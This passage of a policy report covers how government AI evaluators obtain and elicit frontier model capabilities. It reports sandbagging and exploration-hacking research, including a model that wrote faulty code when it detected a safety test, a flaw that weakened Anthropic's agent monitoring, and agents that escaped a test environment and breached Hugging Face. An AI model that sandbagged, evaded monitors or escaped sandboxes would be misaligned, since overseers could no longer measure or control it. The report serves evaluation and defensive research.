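Fine-tuning, which can bring out abilities that prompting misses, needs the most hardware. Ordinary training keeps several other numbers in memory for every weight, and a common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per weight in total. For the trillion-weight model this comes to 16,000 gigabytes, the memory of 200 H100s. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need far less memory, but they still require direct control of the chips.

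A Department of Commerce notice sought a company that could host many open-weight models for CAISI, keep no record of the queries, and give CAISI direct use of chips for any work it chose. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*, the notice was meant to gauge what the private sector could supply, so it doesn't show that CAISI obtained the service.

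### What governments can use

UK AISI has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. This includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,444 H100 chips, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* (2025). The government has also committed £1 billion to expand public computing twentyfold within five years. AISI shares these machines with university researchers, but a few hundred chips for a few weeks would be enough for most fine-tuning an evaluator might want to do.

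The American center is in a weaker position. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that, by March 2026, the center had received $30 million since its founding and had no regular annual funding. The paper, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, calls on Congress to give the center $50–100 million a year.

Classified computing is even scarcer. Evaluators can't send secret data or undisclosed software flaws to a commercial cloud, so any test that uses them has to run on accredited machines. Mahmood writes that such infrastructure "barely exists" in the United States. In 2025 US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 H100 chips for classified work. Its chief data officer said he knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much computing power on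 classified networks. The chips could run one model with a trillion weights but not fully fine-tune it. Commercial data centres built that year had tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

Mahmood is arguing for more spending and so has reason to choose a stark example, and intelligence agencies such as the NSA don't publish what they own. But if the example is at all typical, an evaluator would have trouble finding somewhere to test a model with a state attacker's secret assets. Mahmood proposes secure data centres with at least 100,000 H100s or the equivalent, perhaps within 18 months, which the military, the intelligence agencies and others would share.

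### Spending less

Evaluators can save money by repeating a task only as often as they need to. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced optstop, a free tool that does this automatically. As results come in, the tool estimates a range that probably contains the model's true success rate, and it stops the runs when the range is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. In nine trials, each with about 200 questions and ten planned repeats, optstop saved between 57% and 97% of the runs and hardly changed the scores.

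The savings may be smaller for the tests that matter here. In *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, Pilditch (2026) used question-answering and writing benchmarks instead of long agent runs, and warns that designs with fewer tasks or repeats will save less. Stopping early is most dangerous when a model succeeds very rarely. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop treats the estimate's range as five times wider and so keeps testing for longer. The nine trials never triggered this safeguard because even the weakest model scored about 5%, but Pilditch tested the safeguard separately. The tool reduces only the number of runs, so each remaining run still needs its full token budget.

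To choose that budget, Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. Suppose 100 attempts cost $300 and produce 3 successes with a low cap, cost $700 and produce 14 with a medium cap, and cost $1,000 and produce 16 with a high cap. The cost per success is then $100, $50 and about $63. A criminal with many possible victims would choose the medium cap because it is the best value. An intelligence agency with one particular target would pay for the two extra successes from the high cap, so an evaluator concerned about such an agency should not stop at the cap with the lowest cost per success.

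Extrapolation could save the most money, since an evaluator would run only the cheaper tests and use them to estimate how a model would score with more spending. AISI is developing methods for this but still lists it as an open question. Such estimates are difficult because they depend on how scores change with spending. METR notes in a July 2026 review of ways to measure capability that scores may rise with the logarithm of spending, follow a power law, or show no consistent pattern.

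To illustrate the problem, suppose a model solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Three reasonable curves pass through both points, and they give very different forecasts for 400 million tokens:

| Assumed shape | Forecast at 400 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Levels off at 50 million | 30% |
| Same gain with every doubling | 46% |
| Power law | 95% |

A third measurement would be of limited help, because at 10 million tokens the second curve predicts a score of 17.5% and the third about 12%, a difference that 200 runs would only just detect. Curves from older models are also an unreliable guide, because newer models gain more from extra compute. METR points out that an agent may also work differently if it knows the size of its budget, so its progress 2 million tokens into a long run may not match what it would achieve with a budget of only 2 million.

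Even a correct forecast for the whole suite wouldn't show which tasks the model would solve, and one of them might be the attack that worries officials. Evaluators can reduce this risk by checking part of the forecast directly. If costs rise in proportion to tokens, running 100 attempts to 400 million tokens would cost about $8,000, less than the basic suite.

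## What deeper access to a model reveals

An evaluator with plenty of computing power can still miss an ability if it has only the access a customer has. Developers can also provide a helpful-only model, the model's full reasoning, fine-tuning through their own service, the weights, or on-site access at the company. Each step lets evaluators answer questions that the previous one leaves open, and most steps increase the developer's risk.

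### Prompts, refusals and reasoning

An evaluator using the public interface can find out what anyone with an account could do today with the safeguards on. This costs the developer almost nothing, since it already sells the same access. But a model may score low only because it refused or was poorly prompted.

A helpful-only model rarely refuses requests, so it shows what an attacker could do after getting round the safeguards. People who fine-tune the refusals out of an open-weight model get much the same thing. Developers already lend helpful-only models to outside testers, including METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI. The risk for the developer is that someone who stole a tester's login would get a model that rarely refuses.

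Most frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary, partly because rivals could train their own models on the full text. An evaluator who can read all of it has a better chance of learning why a model failed, and whether it failed on purpose. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues trained a model to write faulty code whenever it saw a sign of a safety test, in this case a line of code that loads AISI's evaluation software, Inspect. Its code passed about 65% of the checks when that line was absent and about 20% when it was present. The model discussed underperforming in its private reasoning, but its public answer contained plausible code and an innocent justification. Even without the reasoning, a second language model that saw only the answers could tell this model apart from models that were simply weaker.

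Full reasoning gives attackers some help in improving their prompts, and anyone running an open-weight model can already read it.

### How fine-tuning brings out an ability

When a developer offers fine-tuning as a service, the evaluator sends training data, the developer adjusts the weights on its own computers, and the evaluator queries the fine-tuned model without holding the weights. The results show what an attacker who can train the model could get it to do.

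Supervised fine-tuning works like a model's original training, but uses worked examples to make the tokens of a good answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of learning from worked examples. A program or a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Either method can bring out an ability that prompting misses. A prompt changes only the text the model reads, so evaluators have to find the right words by trial and error. Training changes the weights, and the errors or scores indicate which way to change them. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. That few parameters can't store much new knowledge, so the model probably had most of the ability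 already.

Reinforcement learning has a weakness, which is that it can reinforce only the successes that occur. One common method makes a group of attempts at the same task and gives attempt *i* the credit

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ,

where r_i is the attempt's score, r̄ is the group's average and σ is the spread of the scores. If every attempt fails, the scores are all the same, no attempt earns credit and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has only a 6% chance of succeeding even once in 640. A model that deliberately avoids good answers can block training in the same way, which Jang and colleagues call exploration hacking.

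In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested elicitation methods on abilities they knew the models had. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good example was often enough, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Examples from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability. Reinforcement learning recovered most of it in coding but did worse in mathematics, where the imitated model was so poor that the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reinforce.

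Those models were small even for 2024, but later work on larger ones found a similar pattern. Jang and colleagues built models with 14 billion weights that kept their scores low through hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on good examples quickly undid this. Ten steps raised one model's score on hazardous biology questions from 80% to 98%.

Evaluators may not have good examples to train a model on if it is better at the task than they are. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tested whether weaker models could supply them. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* reports the results. With a very weak model as the teacher, supervised fine-tuning recovered only 40% of the hidden ability in olympiad mathematics. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, because the model learned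 to fool its grader. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99% across mathematics, science and programming.

But when the model could tell training from real use, the recovery in mathematics fell from 88% to 36%, because the model could stop sandbagging during training and resume afterwards. The sandbagging in this study came from an instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* reports that training removed this kind of sandbagging by making the model worse at following its system prompt in general. Training might work less well on a model that sandbags without such an instruction.

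A fine-tuning service creates another risk for the developer, since a thief with a stolen login might be able to retrain the model. Companies that sell fine-tuning give their customers similar access, but can screen the training material. The evaluator also gives up some secrecy, because the developer can see its training examples. It therefore can't use classified examples unless the developer has cleared staff and computers.

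### The weights themselves

With the weights, an evaluator can also read and change the activations, the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. This may show whether the model is holding something back even when its answers look honest. For instance, researchers can use examples of honest and deceptive activations to fit a probe, a simple formula that scores new activations as one or the other. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes work better on some models than others and generalise poorly between types of deception.

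Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, changed the activations instead. They recorded them while a model answered honestly and while it sandbagged, and found the direction *v* in which the two sets differed. They then replaced each activation *h* with

h − (h·v)v + t\*v,

which removes the model's current position along *v* and puts the honest position *t*\* in its place. On eleven password-locked models with up to 32 billion weights, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction.

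The method requires a sample of honest behaviour, and a model that sandbags on its own initiative might never provide one on the tasks that matter. In addition, a direction that worked for one way of inducing sandbagging failed for others.

A developer takes the greatest risk when it hands over a model's weights, because anyone who copies them can run and retrain the model indefinitely without being monitored. Everyone already has this access to open-weight models. Outsiders who aren't given a closed model's weights would have to steal them, and the most capable states are the most likely to succeed. Methods like Le's give thieves little that is new because, as *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out, anyone with the weights can already bring out hidden abilities by supervised fine-tuning.

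### AISI's auditing game

Researchers at AISI, with colleagues at FAR.AI and Anthropic, compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models. Cedar sandbagged on many tasks and Oak only on hacking tasks. Both imitated a weaker model unless the prompt contained a hidden password. Baobab, Maple and Yew were benign, but the red team gave Baobab and Maple odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on what. It had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, then 80 more in which it could train them.

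Without training the models, the blue team judged only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three benign models and declared Cedar the only one fit to deploy. With training, it judged two correctly, suspecting Cedar and clearing Maple. But it ran out of time to train Oak on hacking tasks and dropped its earlier, correct suspicion of it.

The table covers all ten techniques. The researchers tried those marked with an asterisk only after the game, when they knew the answers.

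| Technique | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Model's outputs | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar, but flagged benign models |
| Trying many prompts | Control of prompts | Raised Oak's hacking score by 8 points, but often helped benign models as much |
| Having the model write the user's messages | Control of the raw text | Sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more than benign models |
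| Deception probes | Weights | Gave high scores to Cedar, failed on Oak, and reacted to double negatives |
| Sandbagging probes* | Weights | About as useful as deception probes; missed Oak |
| Adding random noise to the weights* | Weights | Scores rose about 9% on sandbagged tasks and 4% on others |
| Sparse autoencoders*, which split activations into readable features | Weights | Found some suspicious features, but might also have raised false alarms |
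| Training on one example of the same task | Fine-tuning | Brought out all the hidden ability, but also improved some benign models |
| Training on a different task | Fine-tuning | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse | Fine-tuning | No improvement in any model |

The result for noise is weaker than earlier work suggested. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that noise often greatly improved the performance of sandbagging models and only made ordinary models worse. In AISI's experiments, ordinary models often improved a little too, so a small gain was very weak evidence of sandbagging.

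Training on a single example of the same task worked best, though more for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. When the researchers trained Oak this way after the game, its hacking score rose by 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so most of the gain came from something other than undoing the sandbagging. Baobab, which was not sandbagging, also gained 10 points on a science test. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train on the task itself to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they have detected it.

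The game can't provide detection rates, because it had only one blue team and both sandbaggers came from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B. It may also have been harder than real cases, because the red team trained sandbagging directly into the models, so they didn't have to reason about it in writing, as a model that chose to sandbag on its own might. But a password-locked model follows a fixed rule and may be easier to unlock than one that adapts to the evaluator's methods.

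### Inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside a developer's offices with roughly the access an employee has to its systems, documents and staff. They can check how the company uses and monitors its models internally, which outsiders cannot do by querying a model. For capability tests, they could also see which scaffolds the company's engineers use and ask the engineers why a run failed.

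Charnock and colleagues describe two trials. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. Among other flaws, the researcher found that changing a single setting made the monitoring system misclassify an agent's traffic and become much less likely to check that agent. METR said the flaw would be very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They could not query the model involved, as an ordinary customer can with a released model.

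Embedded evaluators may overhear plans or see code unrelated to their work, so developers risk revealing more secrets than they would with remote testing. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned devices, activity logs and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. American law already places a one-year ban on some senior bank examiners working for a bank they have supervised. Developers also have to spend staff time on the visit, and they risk embarrassing findings.

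On-site testing may improve security. Remote testing exposes login details to the internet, and an evaluator's network may be easier to break into than the developer's. On-site evaluators can fine-tune a model or examine its activations without moving the weights. The attackers with comparable access are insiders, such as an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

### Revealing an ability or teaching one

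If a model does well only after fine-tuning, the training may have revealed an existing ability or taught a new one. The difference matters because an attacker might need only a few examples to unlock a hidden ability, whereas teaching the same ability could take thousands, along with the expertise to write them.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information a model takes in during training:

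EDL = Σ (ℓ_i − L).

Here ℓ_i is the model's error on example *i* just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average error on new examples. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2.

Suppose two models start by guessing at random on questions with four options, an error of 2 bits per question, and both finish training with an error of 0.2 bits. The first gets there after one example, so its error above the final value totals 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, averaging 0.9 bits above the final value, for a total of 900 bits. The second model took in 500 times as much information, although both have the same scores before and after training. In experiments on tasks from arithmetic to science questions, *Bits That Count* (2026) found that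 revealing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level.

Fast improvement doesn't prove that a model already had the ability. The model may only have learned the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. It may also have copied the example. In one of AISI's tests, models played tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always replied in the same way. Training on one winning game took most models close to 100%, but they could win by repeating the moves they had seen.

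Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* discusses using different tasks for training and testing to guard against copying. Le and colleagues, for example, fitted a direction on grade-school science questions, and it also brought out hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects. The models must already have had that knowledge, because grade-school science can't teach it. But Redwood Research warns that a model may sandbag only on the test tasks. Oak did so in AISI's game, where training on other tasks left its hacking score unchanged.

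An evaluator could reduce both problems by keeping the type of task the same and changing the facts it requires. For a test of virology knowledge, this might mean training on questions about some viruses and testing on others. The evaluator would train three models:

- the model under test, on correct answers;
- a second copy of it, on answers in the right format but with random content;
- an older model that is known to lack the knowledge, on the same correct answers.

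If only the first model improves, and does so after a handful of examples, the training probably revealed an ability the model already had. If the copy trained on random answers improves as much, the model's main difficulty was the format. If the first model and the older model both improve slowly with more examples, the training is probably teaching them something new.

### Whether evaluators need fine-tuning access

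Whether evaluators need fine-tuning access depends partly on which attacker they are concerned about. Someone who can reach a closed model only through the public interface can't retrain it, so testing a helpful-only model with good scaffolds covers most of what that person could do. A state that steals the weights can train the model however it likes, so an evaluator that has only prompted the model can't claim to have matched what that state could do. If the developer sells fine-tuning, the evaluator may not even have matched what an ordinary customer could do.

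Sandbagging is a reason to fine-tune a model no matter which attacker evaluators have in mind, because it can make every score obtained without fine-tuning too low. Redwood Research argues that prompting a helpful-only model is enough if any habit of underperforming would also have shown up during helpful-only training and been removed by it. That is plausible for a general reluctance to do harm, but not for a model that sandbags only on a few important tests. Training models not to refuse achieved nothing in AISI's game, which also suggests that a helpful-only model could still be sandbagging.

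Redwood Research thought that the models of the time were not capable of such targeted sandbagging. This is less safe to assume now. Jang and colleagues found that frontier models could reason explicitly about holding back during training when they knew enough about their situation, and did so more often when they had picked up that information from their surroundings. Such reasoning does not show that a model can hold back successfully, and AISI's 2025 report found no cases of models sandbagging without being instructed to. The evidence supports fine-tuning as a precaution, although no one has caught a frontier model hiding a dangerous ability in this way.

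An attacker who can train a model and get the necessary examples benefits as much from a taught ability as from a revealed one, which weakens the objection that training may teach a new ability. Alongside the score, evaluators can report how much training they used and how hard the examples would be to obtain. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. Taylor and colleagues warn that training on another model's answers could disrupt a reasoning model's own way of working, so evaluators should also test the original and keep the higher score.

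The risk of theft is a stronger reason to limit access, but it applies mainly to handing over the weights. The most effective technique in AISI's game needed only one good example and a way to train the model on it, and a developer can provide that training on its own computers. The techniques that needed the weights did worse, and Le and colleagues' more promising method has so far worked mainly on small models built for the purpose. For most purposes, a government evaluator should ask, by law or by agreement, for access to a helpful-only model and its full reasoning, and for the ability to fine-tune it on the developer's premises. It would need its own copy of the weights mainly to run tests that use classified material the developer may not see.

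## How governments obtain access, and how they can lose it

A government can get a model to test by buying or downloading what the developer offers to the public, by making a voluntary agreement with the developer, or by using a legal power to demand access. UK AISI and its American counterpart rely mainly on agreements, while the European Commission has a legal power. In 2026 Britain found that a foreign government can interfere with both purchases and agreements.

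### Buying or downloading a model

An evaluator that buys access gets the same model as any other customer, after release and with the safeguards on, and the developer can close the evaluator's account. Access to an open-weight model is more secure because nobody can take back a downloaded copy. CAISI, for example, needed no agreement with DeepSeek to test DeepSeek V4. But an evaluator that downloads the model at release gets it on the same day attackers can, so its findings come too late to delay the release.

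Foreign governments could not fall back on buying access in June 2026, when President Trump banned foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced Claude models on security grounds. The British government lobbied for an exemption, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*. The US government's answer was "zero chance", according to Stan (2026) in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*. Any effect on AISI was brief, since it was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 by July, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

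### Voluntary agreements

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and giving it that power would take new legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Leading developers have nonetheless let it test their models before release.

The American center's early agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave it access to major new models before and after release. They didn't provide for public reporting of the tests or cover every frontier developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 the center, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says they cover tests before and after release, including in classified settings, with staff from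 other agencies taking part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so a voluntary agreement can provide much more access than the public interface does.

Companies also benefit from giving governments access. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, wrote that companies couldn't run national security tests on their own, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wanted CAISI to publish what it was testing for, because the value of a capability test depends on how accurately it models the attacker. NIST later removed its announcement of the agreements.

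### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a voluntary scheme that works like this:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model passes the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model".
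3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences.

The order states that it doesn't authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model. NIST, the center's parent body, has only a consulting role.

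The threshold concerns hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, though the center could still test it under its own agreements. The government also has to draw out and measure a model's hacking ability before the 30 days begin, to decide whether the scheme covers it. If the testers draw out too little at that stage, a dangerous model never enters the full review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes.

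The order doesn't define "access" either. A developer could take part by providing an ordinary interface with the safeguards on, or it could offer a helpful-only model and fine-tuning. The White House worked out further terms with the companies in a framework that it completed in August but did not publish. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account, based on people briefed at the White House:

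- The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither clearly.
- It excludes open models.
- During the review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.
- "Employees" have limited access during those 30 days. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.

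Leaving out open models is a serious gap for capability testing, because nobody can recall them if testers find a problem after release. It also means evaluators still get the leading Chinese models by downloading them after release.

Outsiders can't check these accounts against the text. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to give key documents to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement reached in September after a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

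On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary accord. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to try to keep their systems from hacking others, and to hire independent auditors to assess whether the systems work as their designers intended. The accord also covers internal controls and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). In December, Reuters reported that the White House had given the companies until the end of the year to hire the auditors. None of the reported terms gives government testers access to a model. An auditor who confirms that a system works as intended may learn little about what an attacker could make it do.

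### The 17-day interruption

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this was already its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, as Stan (2026) recounts in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

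*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, the second time in a month that it had not submitted a model to the institute. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that companies could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported the news the next day, when neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had commented. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the newspaper reports of the decision and of its reversal. The real interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos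 5.1 before the first report and AISI may not have received the withheld models on the day the White House reversed the decision.

The companies seem to have been free to refuse, since the White House made a request and issued no public order. But a developer has good reason to comply with a government that can block its exports, as Anthropic had learned in June, and AISI had no legal power to require access.

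The American concern was reasonable, because a model that finds software flaws quickly could expose American systems. But the request meant that AISI would test the model only after the US had finished. If the US took its full 30 days and the developer released the model soon afterwards, AISI would have little time for its own tests. The two governments could avoid this by testing in parallel, if the US trusts AISI to keep the model secure. When the August framework was ready, it was unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

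### What fits into 30 days

Thirty days was a compromise. A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

AISI's timings from 2024 give a rough idea of the difference. Its automated tests and manual elicitation together took 14 to 28 days, before any work by full expert teams. If the stages run one after another, the windows leave this much time for the experts:

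| Window | Time left for full expert testing |
|---|---|
| 14 days | None |
| 30 days | 2 to 16 days |
| 90 days | 62 to 76 days |

Evaluators can save time by running the stages in parallel and using more computers for the automated tests. Expert testing is harder to speed up because the expert adjusts each attempt after seeing the last one. Checking results can also take a long time. When Mythos Preview found its attack on a weakened version of AES, two researchers needed nearly a month to check it, which would have used up almost the whole window.

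Preparation would help an evaluator more than rushing. It could build its tasks and tune its scaffolds on the developer's previous model, then use the access period to test what is new. It could also agree the fine-tuning arrangements in advance, so that legal and security paperwork doesn't take up the first week.

The White House encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Results from such a model are more likely to apply to the released version, because further training can change what a model can do. But if the testers find something dangerous in the fourth week, the developer has to fix it within days or postpone the launch. Testing an earlier version as well would give more warning. Agreements that continue after release, like CAISI's, partly make up for a short window if the model is closed.

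### Models in use before release

The executive order's window is tied to a model's release to trusted partners, so a developer can use the model internally for months before the window opens. Even if the August framework restricts use by the developer's own staff, that restriction lasts at most 30 days.

A government test shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the breach of Hugging Face. At a security conference in August, OpenAI researchers traced the breach to early May, when agents were working on security tests involving an unreleased model. The agents had trouble completing their tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Nolan writes that these notes developed into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

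Spies can also steal a model as soon as the company has trained it, so the release date matters little to a state with that ability. CAISI has tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements, but the developer decides which models to offer and when. It would be better for government access to begin when a company starts using a model widely among its own staff or lets it act on systems connected to the internet.

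### What EU law allows

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose AI models. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer complies with the law. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are roughly risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can carry out the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts.

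For these evaluations, the Commission can request access through the model's programming interface "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The article mentions neither fine-tuning nor weights, but "further appropriate technical means" is plausibly broad enough to include a helpful-only model and fine-tuning on the developer's own computers. A demand for a copy of the weights would be harder to defend and might have to be settled in court, because the developer could argue that access on its premises would serve the same purpose with less risk of theft.

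The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, only four months before December. For models already on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act also gives the Commission weak grounds for early access, because it largely exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission has a strong claim to test a model that Europeans can already use, but a much weaker one to test a model that its developer still uses only internally.

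### Whether to compel access

Under a voluntary scheme, a company can decline to take part, and careful companies that take part may lose time to rivals that don't. The Congressional Research Service warns that EO 14409 could leave gaps for this reason, or if the criteria are too narrow or the review too short. A law could bind all developers equally and set public terms. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a bill in Congress, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight of frontier models in a civilian-led federal framework.

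Legal power helps only a government that can enforce it. The US has authority over the companies because they are based there, and the EU can threaten their access to a large market. Parliament could make testing by AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer under pressure from Washington might delay its launch there instead. A British law would therefore not have fully protected AISI in September.

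The main argument for goodwill is that elicitation benefits from help that is hard to write into law, such as frank advice from the company's engineers. A reluctant company could comply with a legal demand by providing an ordinary interface and having its lawyers answer questions, whereas companies have often given CAISI models with reduced safeguards by agreement.

Relying on companies' goodwill may also make an evaluator reluctant to publish findings that embarrass them. AISI's record is somewhat reassuring, since it reported weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested and companies kept working with it, and the September interruption came from the White House.

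Voluntary schemes can involve a good deal of pressure. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the American arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Companies deciding whether to join the scheme therefore know that the government can impose requirements on them.

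Keeping a legal power to require access in reserve seems better than relying on developers' goodwill alone. The AI Act already allows this, since the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it requests access. To be useful for elicitation, such a law should guarantee evaluators more access than the public interface provides. It should also set a minimum testing period, whereas EO 14409 sets a maximum. Evaluators and developers could still agree on more access or time than the law requires.

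## Skill with models anyone can download

Open-weight models are the clearest test of a government's elicitation skill, because evaluators and attackers can download the same file. An evaluator that gets a low score from a closed model can blame limited access, but it can retrain an open model as it likes without the developer's permission. Any elicitation gap that remains comes from limits on the evaluator's skill, time, computing power and special assets. Outsiders can also repeat the test, which makes a weak evaluation easier to expose. Because nobody can recall the model, any ability the evaluator misses stays available to attackers.

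### What the team must be able to do

The team first has to run the model correctly. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 35 H100 chips at one byte each. Renting the chips is easier than configuring the model, because small configuration errors can lower scores without any visible fault. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model's weights to its own cloud servers and chose the compressed version that Z.ai seems to offer its customers. It then checked the set-up by reproducing published scores, as it had with DeepSeek V4. On the mathematics tests, leaving out a short prompt from Z.ai about the answer format lowered scores by 5–10%.

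The team also has to find or build a scaffold that suits the model. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and SecureBio, tested whether Kimi K3 could rebuild a published protein-design tool. In a simple scaffold, its version reached 72% of the original's score. In Claude Code it scored zero, probably because the model had trouble calling the scaffold's tools. The scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol changed by at most 1.6 points between the simple scaffold and their own developers' software. Each model was run only once in each scaffold, so the exact figures are unreliable.

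A determined attacker would fine-tune the model for one job, even if that made it worse at everything else. To match that, evaluators need people who can put together good training data in the relevant specialist subject and people who can run the training.

After training a model, governments have to measure what the training gained. Comparing three versions helps: the model as released, one that no longer refuses, and one trained for the task. The difference between the first two scores shows how much refusals lowered the result, and the difference between the last two shows what specialist training added. All three versions should be tested on the same fresh tasks with the same token budget.

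### What state evaluators have measured

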